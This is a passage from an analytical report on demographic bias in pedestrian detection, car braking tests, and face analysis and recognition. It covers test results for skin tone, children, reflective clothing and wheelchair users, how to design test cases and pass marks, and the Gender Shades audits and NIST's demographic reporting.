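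| RetinaNet | 10.8% | 38.8% | 28.0 |
| Average of the other six | 38.3% | 38.5% | 0.2 |
| Average of all eight | 31.1% | 38.6% | 7.5 |

Nearly all of the gap came from two detectors. In the revised paper, the average gap falls to 0.44 points, which isn't statistically significant. Where individual detectors differ significantly, they miss lighter-skinned people more often. In dry weather, for example, RetinaNet missed 3.8% of darker-skinned and 6.6% of lighter-skinned pedestrians, and YOLOX missed 3.5% and 4.2%, respectively.

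The skin-tone labels were the same in both versions, and the four detectors designed for pedestrians had the same miss rates for children to the second decimal place. Only the four general-purpose detectors, including YOLOX and RetinaNet, had new and better results. The most likely explanation is that the researchers ran those four differently the second time, and that the original gap came from how they had first run two of them.

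The finding on children held up. All eight detectors missed children more often than adults, and the average gap was 19.67 points in the first version and 20.14 in the revision. In the first version, Li and colleagues compared children with adults 32 times, once for each detector on each dataset. Thirty of the gaps were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce one or two. For the revision, they also randomly discarded up to four-fifths of the adults to test whether the shortage of children in the data was distorting the result, and the gap barely changed. The gap was larger at night (25.48 points) than by day (22.45).

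The paper's title changed along with its results, from *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* to *Unveiling the Blind Spots* and then *Bias Behind the Wheel*. The old finding still appears in the university's press release, King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), and in a public register of AI incidents, under OECD's *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems* (2023). *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), a study of detection in bad weather, cites the paper by its first title. Carmakers can easily rebut campaigners who quote the 7.5-point gap today.

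The two studies are also less independent than they look. Li and colleagues took their skin-tone labels from BDD100K, and their totals of 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people match those Wilson and colleagues reported for its training set. Both studies therefore rest on the same few thousand large, clear images from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. Judging by the percentages in the first version, only about 116 of the darker-skinned people appear at night. If a detector misses half of them, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. A moderate gap in the dark, where most pedestrian deaths happen, could easily have gone unnoticed.

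The most common objection to both studies is that neither tested a commercial car. Jie Zhang, one of Li's co-authors, replied in the press release that carmakers don't disclose their detection software but usually build on the same open-source systems, so "we can be quite sure" that they have the same problems. Li and colleagues add that Apollo, the driving system made by the Chinese company Baidu, uses detectors from the YOLO family.

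This reply gives reasonable grounds for suspicion but is weak evidence, because a carmaker retrains a detector on its own pictures, tracks people over many frames and may add radar. The revision weakens the reply further, since the open-source detectors turned out to have almost no skin-tone gap to pass on. The inference is stronger for children, because the gap appears in every detector and their size is an obvious cause. More recent research does little to settle the question. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* includes two newer general-purpose detectors, but it examines pose and obstruction and only cites earlier work for the claim that detectors miss darker-skinned people more often.

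Nobody has shown that cars on sale fail to detect people with darker skin, but these studies can't rule it out. Testing this would require real cars, a dark track and mannequins that differ only in skin colour.

### A track test of reflective clothing

*A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind with clothing, run by researchers at IIHS. They drove three small SUVs from the 2023 model year at 40 km/h toward an adult mannequin on a crosswalk at night. The researchers dressed the mannequin in four ways and varied the street lighting between none, 10 lux and 20 lux (the level recommended for US crosswalks). They ran each combination up to three times, with the mannequin crossing from either side of the road, and recorded how much speed the car lost before impact.

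| Clothing, with low beams | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | No braking without street lighting, some with it | Speed cut by 30% unlit, 31% at 10 lux, 84% at 20 lux | Stopped |
| White | Braked under street lighting | Speed cut by about 34% | Stopped |
| Black with a reflective running jacket | Never braked | Speed cut by 53% to 62% | Stopped |
| Black with reflective strips on limbs and joints | Never braked | Never braked | Stopped in all but one trial |

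Across 167 trials the cars hit the mannequin 59% of the time, but the Subaru did so only once. Although reflective strips help human drivers recognise a moving body, they made the Honda and the Mazda perform worse. Both cars braked for the same mannequin in plain black under some of the same lighting. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have processed the strips as separate pieces instead of a whole person. Having radar as well as cameras did not guarantee a response to the strips, since two of the three cars had both, including at least one of the two that failed to respond.

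Kidd and Spivey tested only one car of each model, at one speed, and ran no significance tests. But a few trials can be enough when a car brakes for one outfit and never for another. The results are also hard to dismiss because the cars were ordinary products and the error was a collision. Only the clothing and lighting changed, so each car could be compared with itself across conditions. The Subaru was already on sale and handled nearly every condition, so it is difficult to argue that the task is impossible.

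Kidd and Spivey were cautious about applying this to road workers, whose safety clothing has the strips on bright fluorescent fabric instead of black. AAA (2025), the US motoring organisation, tested that kind of clothing. 105.9 The Brew's *AAA Tests Automatic Braking Technology* (2025) lists the cars as a Honda Accord, a Toyota Camry, a Chevrolet Malibu and a Tesla Model 3, all from the 2024 or 2025 model year and again driven at about 40 km/h. By day the clothing did no harm, and the cars avoided the mannequin 95% of the time. At night its effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025) reports that the Accord was among the cars that did worse with it. AAA still found an overall improvement at night, with cars avoiding the mannequin in 60% of runs, compared with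 none in 2019.

Both organisations suspect that the official mannequin is part of the problem. IIHS had earlier told NHTSA that there was no evidence that systems were tuned only to the adult male mannequin. Kidd and Spivey now warn that detailed mannequin specifications may encourage carmakers to design too narrowly, and they recommend that test organisations vary the clothing. Greg Brannon, AAA's head of automotive research, told Streetsblog USA that carmakers have become good at passing the standard tests but that their systems perform worse outside them. AAA wants high-visibility clothing added to the government's New Car Assessment Program.

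IIHS hasn't followed this advice in its own ratings. Its *Test protocols and technical information*, which has entries as recent as February 2026, still lists a pedestrian protocol from January 2024, a year before the experiment. *Front crash prevention*, IIHS's public description of the test, covers adults and children, several speeds and both headlight settings, but doesn't mention varying the clothing. In October 2026, IIHS (2026) extended its pedestrian ratings to cargo vans and heavy-duty pickups without announcing a clothing test. Reflective clothing therefore remains at level 2 on the scale of uptake. Researchers have measured the failure, but a car can still earn a good IIHS rating without being tested on it.

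## Turning a failure into a test case

To turn "reflective clothing" into a test, an engineer at a rating programme has to know which garment to put on which dummy, how dark the track should be, how fast the car should go and what counts as failing. A group that answers these questions itself keeps more control over the test and removes a common reason for delay, that the test needs more development.

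### Seven fields

A complete test case has seven fields, whether it uses a track, a set of pictures or a set of recordings. The right-hand column shows example entries for an invented speech recognition test.

| Field | What the test owner needs to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Which people the case represents, and how they differ | Adults who grew up speaking the dialect, from several regions and age groups |
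| Target or data | What stands in for them | Phone recordings of 60 speakers, with transcripts that other dialect speakers have checked |
| Conditions | Where, when and how the test takes place | Ordinary calls, half of them from a noisy street |
| Measure | What the tester records | Word error rate for each speaker |
| Runs | How many times, or on how many people | 200 sentences from each speaker |
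| Pass mark | What result is good enough | An average no more than two percentage points above the rate for speakers of the standard variety |
| Place in the score | What happens if the system fails | The developer doesn't release it |

A proposal that leaves the last field blank may have no effect even if the test owner accepts the rest. In nuScenes, for example, the labelled wheelchairs don't count toward the detection score. In the speech example, a developer could meet the pass mark by making the system worse for everyone else, so the specification should also set a maximum error rate.

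Physical tests need much more detail about conditions. For night-time tests, the US braking rule in the eCFR limits wind, road slope and stray light. Testers may work under any phase of the moon, but they may not drive toward it when it is low in the sky. Rules like these help two laboratories get the same result from the same car, and they give a carmaker whose car fails fewer grounds to dispute the result.

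The US rule also has tests in which the car must not brake hard. In one, it drives over a steel plate at 80 km/h, and in another, it passes between two parked cars. Without such tests, a carmaker could pass the pedestrian cases with a system that braked for almost anything. A wheelchair case also needs a matching test in which the car must not brake hard, such as driving past a wheelchair user who is waiting on the pavement.

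The simplest measure is whether the car touches the dummy. ISO (2023), the final draft of an international method for testing pedestrian braking, also includes the speed at which the car last avoids a collision, the speed of the first impact and when the brakes come on. A car that slows to 10 km/h before hitting someone is much less likely to kill them than one that never brakes, although both fail a no-contact test. The extra figures also show engineers whether they are getting closer to a pass.

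### What a test target has to imitate

A test target has to resemble a person to every sensor on the car. Cameras pick up its outline, colours and posture. Some systems also use near-infrared light, where two fabrics that look equally black to the eye can differ in brightness. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, so the target's surface has to reflect them much as skin and cloth do.

Radar detects objects by their echoes. Engineers describe an echo's strength by the target's radar cross-section, which is roughly how big the target appears on radar. Swinging legs and turning wheels also add small frequency shifts to the echo, called micro-Doppler, which help software distinguish a person from a post.

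The target must also survive being hit without damaging the car. This is particularly hard with wheelchairs. A powered chair can weigh more than 100 kg, so a laboratory can't simply push a real one in front of a moving car. A foam chair would be safe to hit but would return little radar echo, so its makers would have to add reflective material and check the echo from every side.

ISO specifies these properties in its 19206 series of standards. The pedestrian part, ISO (2018), covers the size, shape and reflection properties of targets that represent an adult or a child. The cyclist part, ISO (2020), includes requirements for robustness, repair, and the micro-Doppler signals from turning wheels and pedalling. A wheelchair standard could borrow from both, since its target would need a seated person and wheels.

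Skin colour is part of the specification too. The pedestrian part of the ISO standard has a clause on colours and clothing. A contents list from DIN, the German standards institute, includes a procedure for measuring how strongly a pedestrian target reflects infrared. The US rule's range of skin colours allows a dark mannequin but doesn't require one, so a car could pass without being tested on one. Someone proposing a skin-tone test should therefore ask for two mannequins, one near each end of the range, in identical clothes and with a measured reflectance for each.

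ISO (2025) is the part of the series on the platforms and belts that move targets around a track. It covers cars, adult and child pedestrians, cyclists, people standing on scooters, motorcycles and motor scooters, but not wheelchairs. A laboratory could build its own wheelchair target to measure a failure, but a regulator would probably want a standard one.

The organisations involved can end up waiting for each other. ISO based its platform tests on the current protocols of rating programmes, while NHTSA is waiting for someone to standardise a wheelchair mannequin. The series is still growing, though. In August 2025, ISO (2025) published requirements for two stationary dummies, an infant of 9 to 12 months and a two-year-old, and it has listed the pedestrian part as due for revision since October 2024. The platform tests also include the standing scooter even though ISO cites no target standard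 for it, which suggests a new target can come into use before its standard exists.

Developers of a wheelchair target will have to show that measurements of it are repeatable. Albrecht and Davis, two engineers at NHTSA, wrote a report on whether laboratories can consistently measure the radar cross-sections of the adult and child mannequins. Developers would need to run the same checks on a wheelchair target and compare its measurements with those of real wheelchairs and their users.

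### The wheelchair user who travels backwards

Even an excellent wheelchair target represents only some wheelchair users. In *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!*, Treviranus (2017) describes a friend, Adam, who has cerebral palsy and pushes his wheelchair backwards with his feet, craning his neck to see where he is going. He moves faster than most pedestrians, and his path can look erratic. Passers-by sometimes assume he is in trouble and push him back onto the pavement.

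Treviranus directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Canada. In *We Count*, a talk given during the COVID-19 pandemic, Treviranus describes presenting this way of crossing in 2015 to machine-learning models meant to guide automated vehicles through junctions. Every model's decision was to drive on, which would have run the friend over. The developers said to come back when the models had been trained on more data about wheelchair users. When Treviranus did, the models made the same decision "with greater confidence".

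The story is poorly documented and isn't good evidence about any vehicle on the road. Treviranus names no developer, model or dataset, and gives no figures for the models' confidence. The 2017 article predicts that machines will misunderstand Adam but doesn't mention a test, although the test had supposedly happened two years earlier. The friend is a man in the article and a woman in the talk, perhaps to protect someone's privacy or because they are two people. *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles*, Moura's 2022 brief for DREDF, calls the story "anecdotal evidence" and adds that the system failed to recognise the friend as a person, a detail missing from the talk.

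The error is plausible, however. Suppose a program learns only from wheelchairs that move in the direction their occupants face. A rule from the mathematician Laplace puts the chance that the next one will do the same at (n + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of examples so far. After 10 examples that is 92%, and after 1,000 it is 99.9%. Driving software is far more complicated, but it can go wrong in a similar way. Someone who enters the road backwards faces the pavement, so the software may predict that they will return to it. More examples of people travelling forwards would strengthen that mistake.

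Adding "a wheelchair user" to a test suite isn't enough to cover wheelchair users. Trewin (2018) argues in *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* that disability differs from age, gender and race in the "extreme diversity" of its forms and of how people adapt. Whittaker, Alper and colleagues (2019) point out in *Disability, Bias, and AI* that race, class and gender also make life very different for people with the "same" disability. Moura asks for datasets that cover all these differences, but warns that collecting more data about disabled people can expose them to surveillance and discrimination.

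No test suite can include everyone, so a proposal has to choose which differences to cover. For a braking test, the most useful are those a sensor can register, such as seat height, which way the occupant faces, and whether the chair is moved by a motor, the user's hands or feet, or a companion. Some variants would take very little work to add. The US rule requires testers to fix a moving mannequin so that it faces the direction of motion. A laboratory with a wheelchair target could start to approximate Treviranus's friend by turning the target round.

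Developers might still tune their systems to the variants in the suite. Treviranus's article announced a competition that would prevent this by using secret tests of unusual cases. A regulator can't keep a legal requirement secret, but it can publish a range and choose from it on the day of the test. The US rule already does this with speed. In the night-time crossing test, for example, NHTSA may choose any speed from 10 to 60 km/h.

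### A full specification

The specification below is an illustration. It takes most of its track conditions from the US rule's night-time test with an adult on foot.

| Field | Powered-wheelchair user crossing at night |
|---|---|
| Who | Adults who use powered wheelchairs outdoors |
| Target | A seated adult mannequin in a soft chair, with an outline, reflectance and radar echo within the range measured for 30 users in their own chairs |
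| Movement | The target starts 4 m to the right of the car's line of travel and crosses at right angles at 5 km/h, timed so that the middle of an unbraked car would hit it |
| Car | 40 km/h, within 1.6 km/h either way; the driver doesn't brake; low beams, then high beams |
| Surroundings | No more than 0.2 lux of light apart from the car's own; dry, smooth road; no rain or fog; wind no stronger than 6.7 m/s |
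| Variants | Every combination of facing (forwards or backwards), skin colour (darker or lighter) and clothing (black, white, or black with reflective strips), 12 in all |
| Measure | Whether the car touches the target; testers also record the impact speed and when the brakes came on |
| Runs | Five for each variant, so 60 on low beams and 60 on high beams; testers repeat a run only if a speed, path or light reading was outside its limits |
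| Pass mark | No contact in any valid run |
| Counter-test | The target waits beside the road, and the car drives past without braking hard |
| Place in the score | A separate requirement: a car that fails can't get the top rating, whatever its average |

Testing at 40 km/h makes the results comparable with Kidd and Spivey's clothing experiment. At that speed the car covers about 11 m a second. If it can brake at 9 m/s², it needs about 7 m to stop, so it must start braking at least 0.6 seconds before it would reach the chair. At that moment the chair is still almost a metre from the middle of the car's path. The software therefore has to predict where the chair is going, so the direction the occupant faces could matter.

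The chair moves at the same speed as the walking mannequin in the US rule, so if a car stops for the pedestrian but not for the wheelchair user, the chair's speed isn't the reason. A full proposal would also include a daylight version, because a smaller share of deaths happens at night among wheelchair users than among other pedestrians.

A carmaker whose car fails the test will probably say that its software would have recognised a real wheelchair. The group can prepare for this by parking a car at the edge of the track and using its sensors to record both the target and volunteers in their own chairs. Because the car is parked, nobody has to drive at a volunteer. If the software recognises the volunteers but not the target, the target needs more work. If it gives the same result for both, the carmaker's objection is much weaker.

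### What a run without a collision proves

Sixty runs may seem excessive when a car has just stopped perfectly five times. But if a car hits the target in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 3/n rule for tests without a failure is too rough for a handful of runs. The exact limit, with 95% confidence, is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

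p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean runs | Failure rates excluded | Chance that a car failing one run in ten would pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above 95% | 90% |
| 5 | Above 45% | 59% |
| 20 | Above 14% | 12% |
| 60 | Above 5% | 0.2% |
| 300 | Above 1% | Almost none |

Five clean runs are thus compatible with a car that hits wheelchair users 40% of the time.

A rule that allows no failures also rejects many good cars, though. A car that fails 1% of its runs has only a 55% chance of completing 60 without a collision. Allowing one collision in 93 runs would give the same protection against a 5% failure rate, and the good car would pass 76% of the time. However, this test takes 33 more runs, and some people will find it hard to accept a pass mark that tolerates a collision.

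If the 60 runs are spread over 12 variants and the car passes them all, its average failure rate across the variants is probably below 5%. But each variant has had only five runs, so the failure rate for any one of them could still be as high as 45%. A car that hit the backward-facing target in one outfit three times out of ten would have a 17% chance of passing all five runs of that variant. This design is much better at catching a car that never brakes for a particular variant, as in Kidd and Spivey's experiment, because one run is enough. Many variants with a few runs each are the better use of a small budget for a group mainly worried that nobody has tried the backward-facing chair at all.

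A regulator can manage with fewer runs because it can pressure carmakers to do their own testing. NHTSA doesn't allow repeat attempts, so a carmaker whose car fails one run in ten faces a 10% risk of a violation every time the agency tests it. That gives the carmaker a reason to do the sixty runs itself before putting the car on sale. It can do thousands more in simulation, but the reliability of those results depends on how realistic the simulated wheelchair user is.

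### Combining the results

The last field can undo all this work, because a test owner can combine separate results into one score in several ways. Suppose two cars avoid collisions at the rates below, and 80% of the people they meet are adults on foot, 10% are children, 9.5% are cyclists and 0.5% are wheelchair users.

| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Adults on foot | 98% | 82% |
| Children | 96% | 80% |
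| Cyclists | 94% | 80% |
| Wheelchair users | 40% | 78% |
| Average weighted by how common each group is | 97.1% | 81.6% |
| Plain average of the four groups | 82% | 80% |
| Worst group | 40% | 78% |
| Requirement of 75% for every group | Fail | Pass |

Car A ranks first on both averages, even though it hits most of the wheelchair users it meets. Counting each group equally helps a little, because the wheelchair result then lowers car A's score by many points. But good results elsewhere can still make up for that, and car A's maker might find it cheaper to improve the cyclist score than the wheelchair score.

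A worst-group score puts car B far ahead. Choosing by that score protects wheelchair users, but out of every 1,000 people the cars meet, car A hits about 29 and car B about 184, so few people would call car B safer. Worst-group scores also depend heavily on luck when samples are small. If ten groups all have a true avoidance rate of 90% and each gets 20 runs, there is about a 76% chance that at least one will score 80% or less, and the carmaker could then spend a year fixing a problem that doesn't exist.

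A separate requirement has a different weakness, since the outcome depends on the pass mark. At 75%, car B passes despite poor results for everyone, and at 90%, both cars fail. A carmaker also gains nothing by exceeding the mark. It is probably best to require a high minimum for every group and then use an average to rank the cars that meet it. Car A's maker would have to fix the wheelchair failure while keeping its good results for everyone else, and car B's maker would have to improve its results for every group.

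Only the requirement to pass a case puts it at level 4 on the scale of uptake, because a car can fail a case that is averaged into its score and still do well overall. Test owners may refuse to require this, especially while few cars can pass. A group can then ask them to report the wheelchair result separately, beside the overall score. Nobody has to agree on a pass mark for this, and a city choosing a fleet of taxis could set its own.

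## Auditing named companies: face analysis

When the owner of a test won't report a separate result for a group, outsiders can measure it themselves and publish it with the company's name. The longest-documented case began in 2017, when two researchers tested software that analyses faces. NIST, the US standards institute, started reporting face recognition errors by demographic group that same year, before the researchers had published anything. Their audit later helped to expand this official testing.

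### A test set of politicians

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested software that labels a face in a photograph as male or female. They first examined the photo sets that developers already used. One of these, IJB-A, was a US government benchmark that NIST released in 2015. Its makers had tried to make it geographically diverse, but only 22 of the 500 people in it were women with darker skin.

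Buolamwini and Gebru built their own set of faces from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament, which were free to reuse and came with names. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because these countries had many women in parliament and together covered a wide range of skin tones. A dermatologist gave each person a type on the Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers inferred gender from names, titles and appearance. Darker-skinned women (types 4 to 6) made up 21.3% of the set, or about 270 people.

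In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table shows the share of each group that the software mislabelled.

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
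| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

An older photo set, IJB-A, would have hidden most of this. With its mix of people and the same error rates for each group, IBM's overall error would have been about 5% instead of 12%, and Microsoft's about 2% instead of 6%.

Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, so skin tone alone doesn't explain the pattern. It labelled about 93 of the darker-skinned women as men, but only two of the about 318 darker-skinned men as women. Software that tends to label faces male will get nearly all the men right, so part of Face++'s good result for men came from the same tendency that made it mislabel women.

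Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether poorer-quality African portraits explained the gap in error rates by looking at the South African parliament alone. Its 437 portraits were consistent in lighting and pose and included people of both skin-tone groups. The error rates for darker-skinned women there were 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM, while no company misclassified more than 1.6% of the lighter-skinned men. Differences between countries' photographs therefore can't account for the gap. Cameras set up for lighter skin could still have underexposed darker faces within the same parliament, but customers' photographs come from similar cameras, so the products would fail on those too.

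The audit found who the software failed, but the cause is less certain. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that skin tone might be correlated with face shapes or styles of gender presentation that were rare in the companies' training data. IBM later studied its own software and concluded that skin type by itself had very little effect on the label. This conclusion is compatible with the audit, which didn't try to establish the cause.

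### Naming, notice and a second test

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the same portraits through the three companies' updated products. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. All three named companies had released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

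| | Named in 2018? | Darker-skinned women wrongly labelled, 2017 | At the second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | At most 3.1% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% to 16.8% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 4.3% to 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

The overall error rates at the three named companies fell by 5.72 to 8.3 percentage points. All three rates were then lower than Amazon's 8.66% and Kairos's 6.60%.

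Three features of the audit supported one another. Naming the three companies let customers compare them and take their business elsewhere, which an anonymous report would not have allowed. The auditors told the companies their results before publication, which gave them time to check the findings and begin repairs. Because the portraits stayed the same, a second run could show whether a company had made a fix it announced.

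The comparison between named and unnamed companies suggests that naming made a difference, but the named companies weren't chosen at random, and there were only five companies in total. Even if naming had no effect, the two unnamed companies, Amazon and Kairos, would have come out worst by chance one time in ten. Raji and Buolamwini also had no 2017 results for Amazon and Kairos, so those companies may have been improving too, from a worse start.

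General progress could plausibly explain the improvement at Microsoft in particular. Its overall error fell from 6.3% to less than 0.6%, a drop of about 90%, and its error for darker-skinned women fell by at least 85%. This seems more like an improvement for everyone than a fix for one group. But if the whole industry had been improving that fast, Amazon probably would not have misclassified almost a third of darker-skinned women in the second test.

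On the cause of IBM's improvement, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) write in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a NIST study, that IBM had worked on bias "in response, and previously", and had produced a better algorithm. They cite an IBM blog post from February 2018, the month Buolamwini and Gebru presented their paper. A company can't usually rebuild a product in a few days, so IBM had either used the advance notice or started earlier.

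The audit probably caused a good part of the improvement, or at least brought it forward. The improvement is well documented for these portraits, so the failure is at level 5 on the scale of uptake for three products, although no one had required them to pass. The improvement is less certain for other photographs. Official portraits are easy pictures, with steady lighting and people facing the camera, and a company can tune its software to a test set once it is public.

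### Labelling a face and matching two faces

Gender Shades tested gender classification, in which software takes one photograph and chooses between two labels. News reports and campaigners often cited it as proof that face recognition is biased, but Grother and colleagues object that it didn't test face recognition. Recognition software takes two photographs, turns each into a list of numbers and calculates how similar the lists are. If the score reaches a threshold the operator has set, the system reports a match.

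In face recognition, a false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two pictures of the same person. Raising the threshold, which is the similarity score required for a match, makes false positives rarer and false negatives more common. Nearly all systems use one threshold for everybody, so if strangers from one group tend to get higher similarity scores with each other than strangers from another group, the first group will have more false positives.

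NIST ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US police mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. Only the mugshots had race recorded, so for the others NIST used country of birth instead, restricted to 24 countries with little recent immigration from other continents.

False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In the good-quality application photographs, the rates were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Several Chinese algorithms instead had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, probably because of the faces in their training data. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men, and rates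 were also higher for children and old people.

False negative rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three, and not always in the direction Gender Shades would suggest. In the mugshots, Black people had the lowest rates. In the lower-quality border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the highest. Good photographs removed much of the gap in false negatives but left the gap in false positives.

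The consequences depend on the use. A false negative at a phone or a border gate means trying again or finding a member of staff. In a one-to-many search, where the system compares one face with a whole database, a false positive can lead to a false accusation or detention, a central worry about British police forces' use of face recognition. Searching also multiplies the gap. If f is the false positive rate for one comparison and the database holds N people, the chance that a stranger to the database matches somebody in it is

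1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

Suppose the chance of a false match in a single comparison is 1 in 100,000 for one group and 1 in 1,000 for another, a hundredfold gap of the kind NIST found. If the database contains 1,000 people from the same group as the person whose photo is searched, that person has a 1% chance of a false match in the first group and a 63% chance in the second. Not every search algorithm works as a series of separate comparisons, and in 2019 NIST could detect no false positive gap in the search algorithms of several developers, including Idemia and NEC. So developers could already avoid the problem in searches, though most had not.

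### Whether the audits prompted NIST's study

Grother and colleagues at NIST name both MIT audits among the reasons for their study and write that they undertook it "to quantify analogous effects in face recognition algorithms". The organisation that ran the test gave these reasons in a dated report, which is better evidence of influence than most campaigns can offer.

But the same document records that NIST had been publishing demographic results for one-to-one matching roughly every month since 2017 and sending them to developers. Researchers had known about the broad effects of age and sex since 2003. The study also credits a 2016 Georgetown University report on police use of face recognition, which called for testing accuracy by race. Routine measurement (level 3) had therefore begun before Gender Shades appeared. A much larger dedicated study followed the audits and was the first to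 describe these gaps in one-to-many searching. There is no way to divide the credit for it between Georgetown and MIT.

NIST had tested gender classification before the MIT researchers did. According to Buolamwini and Gebru, NIST's 2015 report found accuracy 1.8 to 12.5 percentage points lower for women's faces than for men's. The report used country of origin as a proxy for ethnicity, and none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean. NIST therefore knew that the software was less accurate for women but could not tell which women it misclassified most often.

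By 2019, two years of sending results to developers hadn't closed the gaps. Grother and colleagues suggest this was because developers entering NIST's tests mainly wanted to reduce their false negative rates for everyone, since that was how people compared products. NIST said it would start reporting results in a way that would push developers toward equal false positive rates.

### What NIST publishes in 2026

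NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page now has a public, sortable table of one-to-one algorithms. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to produce three false positives per 100,000 comparisons overall, then measures the false positive rate for each of 50 groups, which are the combinations of five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. The table shows the lowest and highest of the 50 rates and the ratio between them, along with comparisons such as East Africa with Eastern Europe and women with men. For false negatives, it compares only regions of birth.

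*NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported in September that the gaps persisted in the latest results. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a June talk by the lead author of the 2019 study, gives an example. At a single threshold, one algorithm wrongly matched pairs of young men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons, and pairs born in Ghana about once in 1,550.

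NIST publishes one-to-many results for eight groups, formed from two sexes and four regions of birth. Differences between these groups can partly reflect how many people from each are in the database. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives an example in which searches for East Asian women produced false positives about 200 times as often as searches for Eastern European women, and searches for West African women about 19 times as often. The database contained 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women, so the East Asian women had many more people to be mistaken for. Dividing each group's false positive rate by its number in the database changes the ratios to about 60 and 50. This rough calculation assumes that false positives are fairly rare and that the software mostly confuses people with others in their own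 group. But it suggests that West African women would be falsely matched almost as often as East Asian women in a database with equal numbers of each.

NIST doesn't report results by skin tone. The closest group it reports to the darker-skinned women in Gender Shades is West African women, which leaves out everyone of African descent born in the United States.

The tables also have no pass mark for these gaps. Grother stresses that NIST's benchmarks measure performance and are not a certification. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* that new participants in the one-to-many test must now first reach a minimum one-to-one accuracy. Since the test is voluntary, a company that falls short can still sell its product. Buyers can also keep using old software. Grother showed two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years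 apart. Recent algorithms matched them easily, but two algorithms from 2014 did not. An organisation still using a system it bought then has not benefited from the decade of testing since.

### What the international standard requires

Tests like these have also had an agreed method since October 2024, set out in ISO/IEC 19795-10, *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (2024). The standard comes from a joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Anyone claiming to follow it must write a plan before testing that states which groups they will compare, which errors they will measure, how big a difference they are looking for and how many people they need. The plan should also cover the statistical tests and the expected uncertainty.

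The standard also discourages testers from inferring people's groups from the test images, because poor lighting can distort the labels. Testers must establish sex by asking people or by analysing DNA. Gender Shades judged skin type from portraits and gender partly from them, so it would not have met these rules. The rules would not have applied to it, however, because ISO/IEC left out gender estimation, the one task on which outsiders had already shown a large improvement.

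NIST says the standard requires two summary measures of how unequal the error rates are. One is the worst group's rate divided by the geometric mean of all the rates, which for four groups is the fourth root of the rates multiplied together. The other is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality and which runs from 0 (all groups equal) to 1. The choice of measure can decide which product looks fairer, as in this invented example:

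| False positives per million comparisons | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Group 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Group 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Group 4 | 10 | 50 |
| Worst rate ÷ best rate | 10 | 5 |
| Worst rate ÷ geometric mean | 1.8 | 3.3 |

System A is less fair by the simple ratio, but system B is less fair by the geometric-mean measure and the Gini coefficient. Most people would prefer A, because it serves one group unusually well, while B serves one unusually badly. A's maker could also get a perfect score on all three measures by making the software ten times worse for group 1. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) describes research by the testing company Fime and academic partners that found no single measure reliable. A group that wants a fair comparison should ask for the separate error rates as well as any summary of them.

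ISO/IEC set no limit on how large a gap may be. They leave that to regulators and organisations buying software, which may write a limit into their own rules. A city or an airport could therefore require a pass (level 4) in a purchase contract, using the standard's method of calculation, without waiting for NIST or a new law.

### People with facial differences

None of this testing yet produces results for people whose faces differ because of a birth condition, injury, disease or surgery. Some report being locked out of face checks that companies and public bodies use to confirm identity. Even people who object to being in a face database may have to pass such a check to use an essential service.

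NIST's 2019 study was designed to leave such cases out. Grother and colleagues reasoned that injury and disease can change a face quickly, and that studies of broad demographic effects should exclude them where possible. They called separate work on inclusive equipment valuable. The exclusion is a sensible way to isolate the effect of age or region, but it leaves affected people without a figure to cite. In June 2026, Grother listed injury among the remaining causes of error in face recognition, along with very poor pictures, long-term ageing and children. This is level 1 (acknowledged) on the scale of uptake.

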